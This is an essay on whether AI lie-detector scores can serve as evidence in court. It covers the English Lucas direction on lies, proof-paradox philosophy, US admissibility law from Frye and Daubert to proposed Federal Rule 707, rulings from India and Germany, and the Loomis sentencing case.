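English judges have long had to explain to juries how much a lie proves. The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's *R v Lucas (Ruth)* (1981). Ruth Lucas was accused of helping to smuggle cannabis, and Areh, who had pleaded guilty to the same smuggling, testified against her. Because he was an accomplice, the judge had to warn the jury to look for independent support for his story, and suggested that her lies to the court might provide it.

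The appeal judges allowed her appeal on that charge. They held that a lie could support an accomplice's evidence only if it met four conditions:

1. The defendant told it deliberately.
2. It related to a material issue.
3. The motive was "a realisation of guilt and a fear of the truth".
4. An admission or an independent witness showed that it was a lie.

The fourth condition prevents circular reasoning. If the jurors relied on Areh's word to decide that Lucas was lying, and then treated her lies as support for his word, they would be counting it twice.

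Parliament abolished the accomplice rules in 1994, and the strict form of the fourth condition went with them. Judges kept the rest and now apply it well beyond accomplice cases. In *Murray v R* (2016), the Court of Appeal restated that, where the direction is needed, a judge should normally tell jurors that the defendant must have admitted the lie or the prosecution must have proved it beyond reasonable doubt, and that they must be sure there was no innocent reason for it. The Court of Appeal explained in *Bhatti* that the direction is meant to stop jurors from reasoning that a person who lies must be guilty.

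A deception score does badly against these conditions, though not equally badly against each.

An AI lie detector could be most useful for judging whether a falsehood was deliberate. Suppose a bus ticket proves that a suspect was wrong about when he got home. The ticket cannot show whether he lied or misremembered, and a lie detector might in principle help with that. But the false statements that von Schenk and colleagues collected were all inventions, so a detector trained only on those and true statements has had no chance to learn what an honest mistake looks like.

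To judge whether a lie is material to the case, it is necessary to know which part of the statement is false. The text detector gives only one result for a whole statement, and the statements averaged 73 words. If a suspect describes a visit to the pub, a taxi ride and an argument, flagging the whole account does not identify the false part, and a lie about who paid for the taxi may be irrelevant to the case. Detectors that plot a score second by second can narrow down where the lie is.

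A lie-detector score is no evidence of why someone lied. Under *Middleton*, a case that both *Murray* and *Bhatti* rely on, the question for the jury is why this defendant told this lie. Developers label their training examples as true or false but not by the reason for the lie, so the software has no data from which to learn the difference between a lie told out of shame and one told out of guilt.

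The requirement that the lie be proved is the hardest to meet. A flag that raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 63% falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If other evidence proves the lie, the score is unnecessary. In *Murray*, a security guard on trial for a sexual assault had told police that he had no recollection of going behind a building with the complainant, but CCTV showed them entering the area together. A jury could see the problem with his account for itself, and a lie-detector flag on his interview would have added nothing.

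The same judgment covers cases where deciding whether the defendant lied is part of deciding whether he is guilty. The guard also denied knowing that the complainant was in the loading bay with him. The Court of Appeal treated that denial as part of the central question of whether he had assaulted her, so the jury needed no special direction on lies. The ordinary rule that the prosecution must prove its case was enough. Likewise, when a lie detector flags a flat denial, the flag is only weak evidence on the main question, and calling it proof of a lie does not make it stronger.

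### Whether a high probability is enough

So far the problem has been that the probabilities of guilt are too low. If a future detector could raise the probability to 95% or 99%, it would still be disputed whether that justified a verdict. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this question for decades, using cases unrelated to lie detection.

In one thought experiment, a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten have bought tickets. John was there, and we know nothing else about him. The probability that he got in without paying is 99%. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to convict him on that figure, yet many would accept a conviction based on a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were wrong one time in a hundred. This is the proof paradox. The philosopher Lewis Ross, in a survey of the proposed explanations, notes that psychologists have confirmed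 in experiments that people are reluctant to convict on this kind of statistical evidence.

In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car and drove off. She sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. Most of the buses there belonged to that company, but she lost, and the state's highest court upheld the decision in 1945. The philosopher Martin Smith points out in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that she should have won under the textbook standard for civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than false.

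Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, looked for the answer in causation. In her version, a cab causes an accident, and there is a 60% probability that it belonged to the Red Cab company. If a witness reports seeing a red cab, the cab's colour helped to cause the report. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such causal link to the accident. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her objection is that a court that relied on the share and got the answer right would be right by luck.

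Her test is more favourable to a deception score than one might expect, because the score comes from the suspect's own words, face or voice, so his conduct helps to cause it. But the lie has to be the part of his conduct that causes the score. If the detector responds to a second-language accent, or to whether the speaker is a woman, as a detector could on the courtroom clips that Camara and colleagues examined, then something about the speaker unrelated to the lie causes the score.

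The causal test also has a weakness, because John's conduct does slightly affect the statistic. If he had bought a ticket, there would have been eleven ticket-holders instead of ten. Chiao (2023) makes this objection in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, using a similar puzzle about prisoners in a yard. A defender of Thomson would need to explain why such a small causal link doesn't count.

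Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask instead what the court would have believed if the facts had been different. Someone who buys one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets does not know that it has lost until the result comes out, however long the odds. Someone who reads the winning numbers in the newspaper does know, even if misprints make the chance of error the same. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed its number and the reader would not have believed that it had lost, whereas the odds would have been the same.

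They call this property sensitivity, but "tracking" is less easily confused with the sensitivity of a detector. A belief tracks the truth if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A conviction based on the video tracks the truth, because an innocent John would most probably not have appeared in it. A conviction based on the stadium figures does not, because John would have been convicted even if he had bought a ticket.

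Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should care, for its own sake, whether evidence tracks the truth. They ask the reader to choose a criminal justice system for their children. In one system, courts convict only on evidence that tracks the truth. In the other, the evidence doesn't have to track the truth, but courts convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing the first would be perverse.

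Their practical argument concerns incentives. If a court will convict on the stadium figures, John gains almost nothing by buying a ticket, since the verdict will be the same either way. If the court relies on the video, he can avoid conviction by paying. The threat of punishment deters people only when the evidence depends on what each person does.

A deception score falls between the video and the stadium figures. The text detector flags a liar 81% of the time and a truthful person 47% of the time. If a flagged person had been telling the truth, the detector would have been only slightly more likely than not to pass them, at 53%. For an alibi, on the rates assumed earlier, a guilty person has a 77% chance of being flagged and an innocent person has a 54% chance. Staying innocent therefore lowers a person's chance of being flagged, but an employee who knew that his firm relied on such flags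 could reasonably feel that honesty offered him little protection.

Smith argues that a high probability of guilt is not enough to justify a verdict. It must also be abnormal for the evidence to be misleading, so that any error would need an explanation. In one example, looters carry a hundred televisions out of a shop and the till shows that one customer paid. Police stop Joe with a television. If he turns out to be the customer who paid, the error needs no explanation, because someone had to be that customer. If a witness swears that she saw Joe steal it and he did not, something must have gone wrong. She may have lied, confused him with someone else, or seen him in bad light.

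The text detector fails that standard because it flags 47% of true statements, so another false flag needs no special explanation. A much better detector would be a harder case. If it were wrong once in 200 statements, a false flag might well seem to need an explanation, as a false breathalyser reading does. But a technician can check whether a breathalyser was out of calibration, and a lawyer can ask a witness how far away she was standing. When developers can't explain why their software flags people, as the makers of Silent Talker acknowledge they can't, nobody can do an equivalent check, so errors are hard to find as well as to explain.

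Smith's account may exclude too much evidence. He holds that a DNA match fails his test when police found the suspect by searching a database and have no other evidence against him. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if such a match fails, virtually every other kind of evidence used at trial fails too. Anyone who wants to rule out deception scores on Smith's grounds therefore has to explain why fingerprints would still pass his test.

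### Evidence about this person, or about people like them

A simpler complaint underlies all three accounts, which is that a deception score compares a person with strangers, while a trial is supposed to be about the person. Chiao traces this to the intuition that proving a fact about a crowd of similar people is very different from proving it about one person. He thinks this intuition explains much of the unease about algorithms in court, but he does not share it.

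He replies that nearly all evidence rests on facts about other people. A witness who picks out the defendant is useful only because people are generally fairly good at recognising faces. A fingerprint or DNA match matters because few other people would match. A judge who refuses bail because of a man's drug use, unemployment and behaviour in court is generalising from earlier defendants, just as a risk-scoring program does. The program's generalisations have at least been tested, while the judge's rest on personal experience.

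Enoch and colleagues accept part of this, although they defend the distinction between individual and statistical evidence. They warn that describing individual evidence as "about the individual" renames the problem without solving it, because a statistic about a group also indicates something about each member.

Chiao also doubts that evidence has to track the truth in the individual case. He would judge a method as doctors judge a medical test, by its rates of false positives and missed cases in the long run. If one method convicts fewer innocent people over many cases, he sees a reason to use it, though other values may outweigh it. The loss of deterrence may often be small, because most people refrain from assault for moral reasons and not because of how courts weigh evidence.

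The objection that a score is "only statistics" is not enough reason to exclude it, because the same reasoning would also exclude witnesses and fingerprints. But this argument supports a score only if that score has a good record over many cases like the one before the court, and existing deception scores lack such a record.

Chiao observes that a base rate depends on which population one chooses, and the prisoners in the yard give a rate of 99% only because the puzzle leaves everyone else out. A detector's error rates depend on the population too. The ratio of 1.7 comes from volunteers writing a paragraph about their plans. A warehouse worker denying a theft in his second language, to a manager who can dismiss him, is in a very different situation, and nobody has the counts for people in his position. An expert on a DNA match can estimate how often the profile occurs in a defined population,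 but an expert on the worker's denial could give the court only the volunteers' figure and a guess at how much worse the real one is.

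## The case for and against admitting scores in court

An expert who had only the volunteers' figures might still tell a jury something useful, but a judge decides whether the testimony is admissible before anyone weighs it. American judges have ruled on lie detectors for more than a century, and the test many of them applied to every kind of new scientific evidence came from a lie-detector case.

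### From Frye to Daubert

In 1922 James Frye stood trial in Washington, D.C. for murdering a doctor. He had confessed, then recanted. William Marston, a psychologist, examined him with a lie test that measured systolic blood pressure and believed his denial. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify or run the test in front of the jury, which convicted Frye. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court upheld both refusals. It held that the science behind an expert's opinion must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's test had not.

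Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use this test. It spares judges from evaluating the science themselves, but the result depends on which experts the court consults. Polygraph examiners accept the polygraph, for example, while many psychologists do not. For an AI lie detector, those experts could be the engineers who build such tools or the psychologists who study lying, and a vendor would prefer the engineers.

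In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Judges now had to examine the method itself, considering whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether any standards control its use. General acceptance became one consideration among several.

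Those considerations now underlie Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses. The expert's evidence must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh. Rule-makers therefore amended Rule 702 in 2023 to state that the party offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the evidence more likely than not meets them (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

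AI lie detectors meet some criteria for admissible evidence reasonably well, since anyone with labelled recordings can test them and researchers publish their results. They do badly on error rates, because the published rates come from volunteers, game shows and a few doubtful courtroom clips. They do worst on reliability in the case at hand, because their accuracy tends to drop with unfamiliar people and settings.

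The best argument in *Daubert* for admitting scores is the justices' statement that the usual remedy for "shaky but admissible evidence" is cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions to the jury. In *United States v. Posado* (1995), a federal appeals court concluded that *Daubert* ruled out an automatic ban on polygraph evidence, and that trial judges had to consider each request to admit it. Most judges who have done so have still excluded the evidence.

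### A passed polygraph and a brain scan

Edward Scheffer, an airman, worked as an informant for Air Force drug investigators. An Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph and saw no sign of deception when he denied having used drugs since he enlisted. A urine sample he had already given then tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, he testified that he had not knowingly taken the drug and asked to introduce the polygraph result to support his testimony. The judge refused because a military rule bars all polygraph evidence, and the court-martial convicted him.

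In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that scientists disagreed sharply about the polygraph. Some put its accuracy at 87% in the laboratory, while others found it little better than a coin toss in the field. Given that disagreement, a government could reasonably exclude every result without holding a hearing on each one. Scheffer had still been able to tell the court his story himself.

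Thomas also argued that a polygraph examiner intrudes on the jury's work. He reasoned that a fingerprint or DNA expert tells jurors something they could not otherwise know, while an examiner only adds another opinion about whether a witness is honest. Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues agreed with the result because of the scientific dispute, but thought Thomas's argument about juries underestimated them. Kennedy also doubted that a total ban was wise, and saw a tension between the ban and the government's own heavy use of polygraphs. *Scheffer* therefore permits a ban on lie-detector evidence but does not require one, and the claim that such evidence usurps the jury's role has never had a majority on the Supreme Court.

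The nearest precedent for AI lie detectors is *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies served nursing-home patients, was charged with overbilling public health insurance. His defence hired Steven Laken, head of the company Cephos, to scan his brain while he answered questions about the bills. The scan used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow to find the most active regions of the brain. Software then compared the activity with patterns researchers had found in volunteers who lied.

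Semrau passed a scan about one set of billing practices and failed a scan about another. Laken blamed fatigue, repeated the failed scan with simpler questions, and reported that Semrau had passed. The trial court excluded the evidence, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed. The judges accepted that researchers had tested the method and published their work, but nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory. Most of the volunteers in those studies were much younger than Semrau, who was in his sixties. Laken conceded that he could not say whether any particular answer was true, only that Semrau had been truthful overall.

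The court also objected under Rule 403, which lets judges exclude evidence when its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The defence had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution. If Semrau had failed them all, nobody outside his legal team would have found out, so he risked nothing by taking them.

All of these objections apply to AI lie detectors today, but all except one concern the state of the evidence, which further research could change. The magistrate judge who first heard the *Semrau* dispute wrote that better testing and wider scientific acceptance might one day make such scans admissible, even without a precise real-world error rate.

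### New Mexico, India and Germany

New Mexico has admitted polygraph evidence since the 1970s. Its rule lets the trial judge decide whether to admit a result and sets conditions on the test. The examiner must have years of experience, record the whole session and score the charts numerically. A party who wants to use a result must give notice before trial and hand over the charts, the recording and a list of any earlier polygraphs the person took on the same matter, with their results. In *Lee v. Martinez* (2004), the state's supreme court considered abolishing the rule but kept it after reviewing the National Research Council's critical report. The judges reasoned that cross-examination and opposing experts could deal with the polygraph's weaknesses.

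In 2018 a New Mexico trial judge also admitted a result from EyeDetect, a newer eye-tracking test, which a defendant offered in his own favour. The conditions in the polygraph rule do not fully suit such a test. A second examiner can rescore a polygraph chart by hand, but checking an algorithm's score requires access to the algorithm.

An Indian court had gone much further ten years earlier. In June 2008 a judge in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic and sentenced her to life in prison. Investigators had put electrodes on her scalp and read out first-person statements about the crime, including one about buying the poison, while she sat in silence. Software labelled some of her brain responses as signs of "experiential knowledge", meaning that she remembered doing the things described rather than hearing about them. The judge also relied on circumstantial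 evidence and treated the test as support for it. The Bombay High Court later released Sharma on bail while she appealed.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India ruled on brain-signal tests, polygraphs and interrogation under sedative drugs. It held that forcing anyone to undergo them violates the constitutional rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. The court also barred the results of voluntary tests, because people do not consciously control their responses during them, but it allowed physical evidence that investigators find with the help of a voluntary test.

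The reasoning in *Selvi* fits some AI lie detectors better than others. It clearly covers eye-tracking, because people cannot choose how their pupils react. It covers text analysis less clearly, because people choose the words in a written statement, though not the statistical pattern that the software finds in them. Half of the judgment also depends on consent, but a detector can analyze an old recording or email without the person's knowledge, so nobody asks for their consent.

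In 1954 Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that a polygraph test violates human dignity even if the accused asks for one. In 1998 it withdrew that objection to voluntary tests but called the polygraph "wholly unsuitable" as evidence, because no bodily reaction is specific to lying. It repeated the ruling in 2010. The change of reasoning matters in practice because better technology could in principle overcome an objection about reliability.

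Some lower courts in Saxony disagree. The Dresden appeals court held in 2013 that a polygraph could help clear an innocent parent in a custody dispute, and in 2017 a local court in Bautzen cited a favourable polygraph as one reason for acquitting a defendant.

### Schauer's case for admission

The fullest argument for admitting scores comes from the law professor Frederick Schauer in *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010). He wrote about brain scans, and accepted that the research on them fell short of scientific standards. But he argued that those standards should not decide the legal question, because a scientist who doubts a finding can wait for better data, while a court has to reach a verdict with the evidence it has.

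Schauer argues that jurors judge honesty poorly, so excluding a flawed detector may leave them relying on something worse. American judges commonly tell jurors to consider how a witness behaves on the stand.

Jurors can probably judge honesty better than the 54% accuracy of unaided people in experiments suggests. Those volunteers watched short clips, while jurors also hear other witnesses, see documents and watch a lawyer confront the speaker with contradictions. A supporter of admission can answer that jurors would consider the score alongside this other evidence. The question is then how much the score would add. On unfamiliar recordings, detectors such as DecepGPT are only slightly more accurate than the average viewer. The score would add even less if the software reacts to the same nervous mannerisms as the jurors, because it would mostly repeat an impression they had already formed.

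He next argues that courts admit weak evidence every day. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. A prosecutor may show that the accused owed money, or that someone saw a car like his near the scene. Neither comes close to proving guilt, but jurors are supposed to combine many such pieces of evidence. A flag from von Schenk and colleagues' text detector has a likelihood ratio of 1.7, which clearly meets the Rule 401 standard.

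Courts have good reason to ask more of experts than of an eyewitness who identifies a car. Jurors know roughly how easy it is to mistake one car for another, but not how often a classifier mistakes an honest person for a liar. This objection has limits, because an expert could tell them the rate and let them adjust. But deception scores differ from most weak evidence because nobody knows how weak they are in the case at hand. A jury could give a likelihood ratio of 1.7 the small weight it deserves, but it can't properly weigh one that might be 3 or might be 1.

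Defenders of admission also point out that courts have accepted forensic methods with poor foundations, such as bite-mark comparison. That is inconsistent, but courts could just as well fix it by excluding bite-mark evidence.

Schauer's strongest premise is that evidence far too weak to convict someone may be strong enough to raise a reasonable doubt. A rule that excludes the evidence for both purposes ignores this difference. Most legal systems also treat imprisoning an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one, so they have reason to be less strict about evidence that favours the defence.

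### Admitting scores only for the defence

The arithmetic supports Schauer here. The text detector passed 53% of true statements and 19% of lies, so a pass is about 2.8 times as likely for an honest denial as for a false one. If the other evidence put the probability of guilt at 95%, a pass on a flat denial would reduce it to 87%, which many jurors would consider too low to convict. If the other evidence put it at 99%, a pass would leave it above 97%, so the score would matter mainly in close cases.

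American law already has a similarly lopsided rule for character evidence. Prosecutors generally cannot be the first to offer evidence that the accused has a bad character, but the accused may offer evidence of a good one. The prosecution may then rebut it. A rule that lets only the defence introduce deception scores could work the same way, with prosecutors allowed to respond with the detector's error rate or a competing expert.

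Defendants can mislead a jury by choosing which results to show. Suppose a liar privately tries five different detectors, each as accurate as the text detector and each making its mistakes independently. He has about a 65% chance of passing at least one, compared with 98% for an honest person. If the jury hears only about the pass, the jurors will believe its likelihood ratio is 2.8 when it is really about 1.5. Detectors are cheap and fast, so a defendant could easily run 20. The Sixth Circuit worried about this when Semrau's lawyers kept his scans private.

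New Mexico's requirement to list earlier tests is a sensible remedy, and a court could strengthen it by ordering a single test on a detector that both sides had agreed on in advance, and admitting the result whichever way it came out. But then the rule would no longer favour only the defence. Going by the volunteers' figures, an innocent defendant would face a 47% risk that the detector would flag his honest denial, and a good lawyer would tell him to refuse the test.

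Agreements to admit lie-detector results have gone badly before. Emmanuel Mervilus was sure he would pass a polygraph, so he agreed beforehand that the result could be used at his trial in New Jersey. He failed, and the jury that convicted him heard about it.

A score that favours the accused can also harm complainants, as well as weaken the prosecution's case. In many sexual assault cases, the accused and the complainant give opposite accounts, so a score that supports his denial in effect implies that she is lying. If the court then lets the prosecution submit her testimony to a detector, complainants will feel pressure to take a test. If it doesn't, the jury will have a score for only one of the two people whose honesty it has to judge.

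Admitting scores could also hurt defendants who don't offer one. Once jurors learn that innocent people can submit a passing score, they may wonder why this defendant has not. Jurors can still notice the missing score even if the judge forbids prosecutors from mentioning it.

A total ban can also hurt the defence, as *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995) illustrates. Prosecutors in Washington state did not disclose that a witness against Dwayne Bartholomew had failed parts of a polygraph. The Supreme Court held that they had not violated his rights, partly because the result was inadmissible and so was not evidence at all. If police forces start to score witnesses routinely, the same reasoning could let them withhold a score that favours the accused, even if it might have led his lawyers to something useful. A rule could prevent this by requiring disclosure of scores even when they are inadmissible.

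### Cross-examining a model

Defendants in American criminal trials have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that raw data from a laboratory machine were the machine's statements, not the technicians', so the right did not cover them. Furman notes that in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) the Supreme Court stopped an expert from passing on an absent analyst's drug-test findings. A defendant may therefore be able to question the person who ran a test, but has no right to question the program that reached the conclusion.

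Cross-examination would work poorly on a deception score. The developer can describe how the company trained the detector, but often cannot explain why a particular person scored 0.8. Some vendors would also refuse to disclose the training data or the program, claiming they are trade secrets.

Legal scholars have proposed several replacements for the missing cross-examination. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts should treat some machine outputs much like human testimony. Her suggestions include rules for designing and operating the machine, access for the other side before trial, the chance to challenge the machine's reliability using its earlier errors, and in some cases a requirement of independent evidence pointing to the same conclusion. Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), would go further. They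 argue that people can build models simple enough to understand without losing accuracy, so the government should have to justify using an opaque one against a defendant.

Courts have begun to give defendants some access to the software used against them. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to let defence experts examine the source code of its DNA-matching software. The code of a trained lie detector would reveal much less, because what the model learned is stored in millions of numbers that no expert can interpret. To test the detector, the defence would need to run it on hundreds of statements known to be true or false, made by people who resemble the accused in age, accent and situation, which few defendants could afford.

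The transparency that Garrett and Rudin propose does not make unreliable signs of lying reliable. If a transparent model flagged a statement because it contained few names and places, the defence could at least contest the result by explaining that the defendant had been half asleep. But a simple, fully explained rule that liars say "I" less often would still be wrong about most of the texts that Velutharambath and colleagues collected.

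### Who decides whether a witness is honest

In *Scheffer*, Justice Thomas argued that judging honesty is the jury's job, however good the machine. That argument did not win a majority, but it remains a separate objection to admitting scores. Part of the concern is practical, because jurors may defer to a number that looks scientific. Experiments can test whether they do. But even if jurors weighed scores perfectly, some people would still object to a court convicting a man because software rated his account as false. They would say he is entitled to have his account considered by people who can be persuaded.

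That argument goes too far if it rules out all expert help. Courts let experts explain why abused children delay reporting or why eyewitnesses misremember faces, and that evidence also influences whom the jury believes. A better distinction is between evidence that gives jurors a reason they can assess and evidence that gives them only a conclusion, as a deception score does. An expert on memory, for example, explains that stress makes identification less reliable and leaves jurors to apply this to the witness.

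Germany draws the same distinction more formally, because its professional judges must explain their verdicts. Section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the court to decide according to its free conviction, based on the whole hearing. To convict, judges must be personally convinced of guilt and must give written reasoning that a higher court can check. They consider it their own task to assess witnesses, and call in a psychologist only in unusual cases, such as those involving a very young child.

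Since 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required psychologists who assess a witness's statement for a court to start by assuming that the statement is untrue. The psychologist then looks at features such as its detail and consistency, and asks whether a liar with the witness's abilities and knowledge could have produced it. The judge can follow every step and reject any of them.

Rodenbeck's *Lügendetektor 2.0* (2020) raised the prospect of AI that detects knowingly false statements in German criminal proceedings. Even a more accurate tool would face a problem under section 261, because a judge who writes "the software rated his denial 0.8" gives an appeals court nothing to check except the software's record. If she has other reasons to disbelieve the accused, she can state those and leave the score out, but if the score tipped her decision, she cannot explain why she is convinced.

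A defender of scores could answer that judges already rely on instruments they do not understand, such as breathalysers and DNA software. That answer would be persuasive if deception scores had a comparable record. Even then, a judge has no view of her own about the alcohol in someone's blood, but she has listened to the accused and is supposed to have a view on whether he is telling the truth.

### Proposed Rule 707

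The United States has come close to adopting a general rule for machine-generated evidence. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, had noticed a gap. Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but if a technician who only ran the software presents its output, it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the software works.

The first draft of Rule 707, which the committee published for comment in August 2025, would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the requirements of Rule 702 whenever a human witness giving the same opinion would have to. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. By coincidence, the military's ban on polygraphs and New Mexico's rule admitting them are also numbered 707.

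The US Justice Department opposed the draft of Rule 707 from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported that the department cast the only vote against publishing it. In a February 2026 letter, included in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the department wrote that there were few if any real cases in which the existing rules had failed. It feared that lawyers would use the new rule to demand proof of reliability for security cameras, door-badge logs, phone extractions, hospital monitors and accounting software, which courts now accept with little dispute. It also argued that Rule 702 already covers any output that needs an expert, and that Rule 707 would not apply to the rest.

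Roth disagreed with critics who feared that Rule 707 would itself invite AI evidence without an expert. She told the committee that, as things stand, a judge could admit a program's analytical conclusion through a lay witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes her reply that "the status quo already allows this." Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from an AI tool's inferences about the people in them.

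Public opinion divided almost evenly. Furman reports 59 written comments by the deadline, of which three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee then rewrote it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, which answers much of the complaint about cameras and door logs. The party offering the evidence must give notice and show that it:

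1. will help the jury or judge;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee preferred this flexible version to a stricter one that would also have required an expert to face cross-examination at trial.

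The draft note that accompanies the rule covers many of the problems with deception scores. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the result can be reproduced, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the result could overcome that by showing how the developers trained the system and producing validation studies with a low error rate. The makers of Silent Talker say they don't need a working model of how it decides, so they would have to meet this requirement, and they lack the studies.

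The committee acknowledged that even if the judge admits the output, being unable to cross-examine a machine remains a concern. It suggested telling jurors that such evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Rule 707 would have a limited effect on lie-detector evidence, because a party who called an expert to explain a score would already face Rule 702, as Semrau did. Rule 707 would matter if, for example, a lawyer played a deposition video with red bars across it and called only the assistant who had uploaded the file.

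On 7 May 2026, the committee unanimously decided to study the revised draft further instead of publishing it again. The Justice Department said it would rather have no Rule 707, since judges can already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. In early June, the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for more work, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

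The prospects of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 have since worsened. The advisory committee planned an October symposium where one question was whether the rule was necessary at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the lobby group Lawyers for Civil Justice. The committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, the other AI problem on its agenda, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in the autumn that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until one does, a federal judge ruling on a deception score offered without an expert must rely on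 the general rules about relevance, lay witnesses and unfair prejudice.

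## What "supplementary guidance only" means in law and policing

A police force can avoid much of the argument over admissibility by promising to treat a deception score as supplementary guidance only. That promise can mean at least three things, some of which protect an accused person far better than others.

Suppose a detector flags as a lie a man's denial that he burgled a shop. Under a lead-only rule, detectives may use the flag to decide what to check next, but no judge or jury hears about it. Under a one-factor rule, the people deciding the case see the flag and weigh it with the other evidence. A corroboration rule also lets them weigh it, but only if independent evidence supports it.

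A ban on "solely automated" decisions, which people often confuse with these rules, requires a person to make the decision but doesn't limit what that person may rely on.

| Rule | May detectives follow up the flag? | May the court weigh it? | Could the flag alone convict him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead only | Yes | No | No |
| One factor among several | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corroboration required | Yes | Only with independent evidence | No |
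| No solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a person makes the decision |

### Leads that never reach a court

England and Wales have a clear rule that polygraph results may be used only as leads. The government can make polygraph tests a condition of release for serious sexual offenders, and in 2021 Parliament added terrorist offenders (Better Regulation, *Polygraph licence conditions for terrorist offenders*, 2021). Section 30 of the *Offender Management Act 2007* bars evidence from these tests in any prosecution of the released person, including both his physical reactions and anything he says during the session. Excluding his words matters because people who expect a machine to expose them may confess, and a rule that excluded only the physical reactions would let prosecutors use the confession.

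Police may still act on what he says. If he admits to having a secret phone, officers can look for it, and prosecutors can use whatever officers find on it. Section 30 also doesn't cover recall, the decision to return someone to prison for breaching the conditions of his release, so a polygraph session can help send him back without a jury hearing about it. An admission during the test can justify recall. The law firm Kingsley Napley writes that a failed test alone cannot, though it finds the official explanatory notes contradictory.

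Everyone in this scheme already has a conviction, so the tests are a way to supervise them. A rule that results may be used only as leads is harder to apply in a live investigation, where detectives are looking for evidence that could convict the person they tested.

### One factor among several

The best-known one-factor ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk. The sentencing judge saw his scores and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that using the program violated his right to due process.

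The court disagreed for three reasons, which Afroze criticises in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*. The judges held that the score had not determined the sentence, but Afroze answers that people anchor on a number even when told not to. The court also noted that Loomis had received the score and a general description of the program, but these did not include the data or weights he would have needed to contest the score. Finally, it held that he could have called an expert, but few defendants can afford one.

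The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required any report containing it to carry written warnings about the score's weaknesses. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack read the ruling as allowing judges to consider the score but not to rely on it.

That distinction is hard to apply. Flags from the text detector built by von Schenk and colleagues have a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Under the illustrative 95% standard for conviction, a flag on a flat denial would decide the verdict if the other evidence put the probability of guilt between about 92% and 95%. In all other cases, the verdict would be the same without the flag. If the standard is "more likely than not", as in most civil cases, the flag decides every case where the other evidence puts the probability between 37% and 50%.

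A score that has any influence will sometimes decide the outcome. A rule that the score may be only one factor in a decision can sensibly limit its influence, but only if judges and jurors give it roughly the weight it deserves. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the score did not harm Loomis, but the judge also did not need to see it.

*Loomis* also concerned sentencing, where judges routinely hear predictions and background information that a jury deciding guilt would not hear. The case therefore offers little support for using a deception score to decide whether someone committed a crime.

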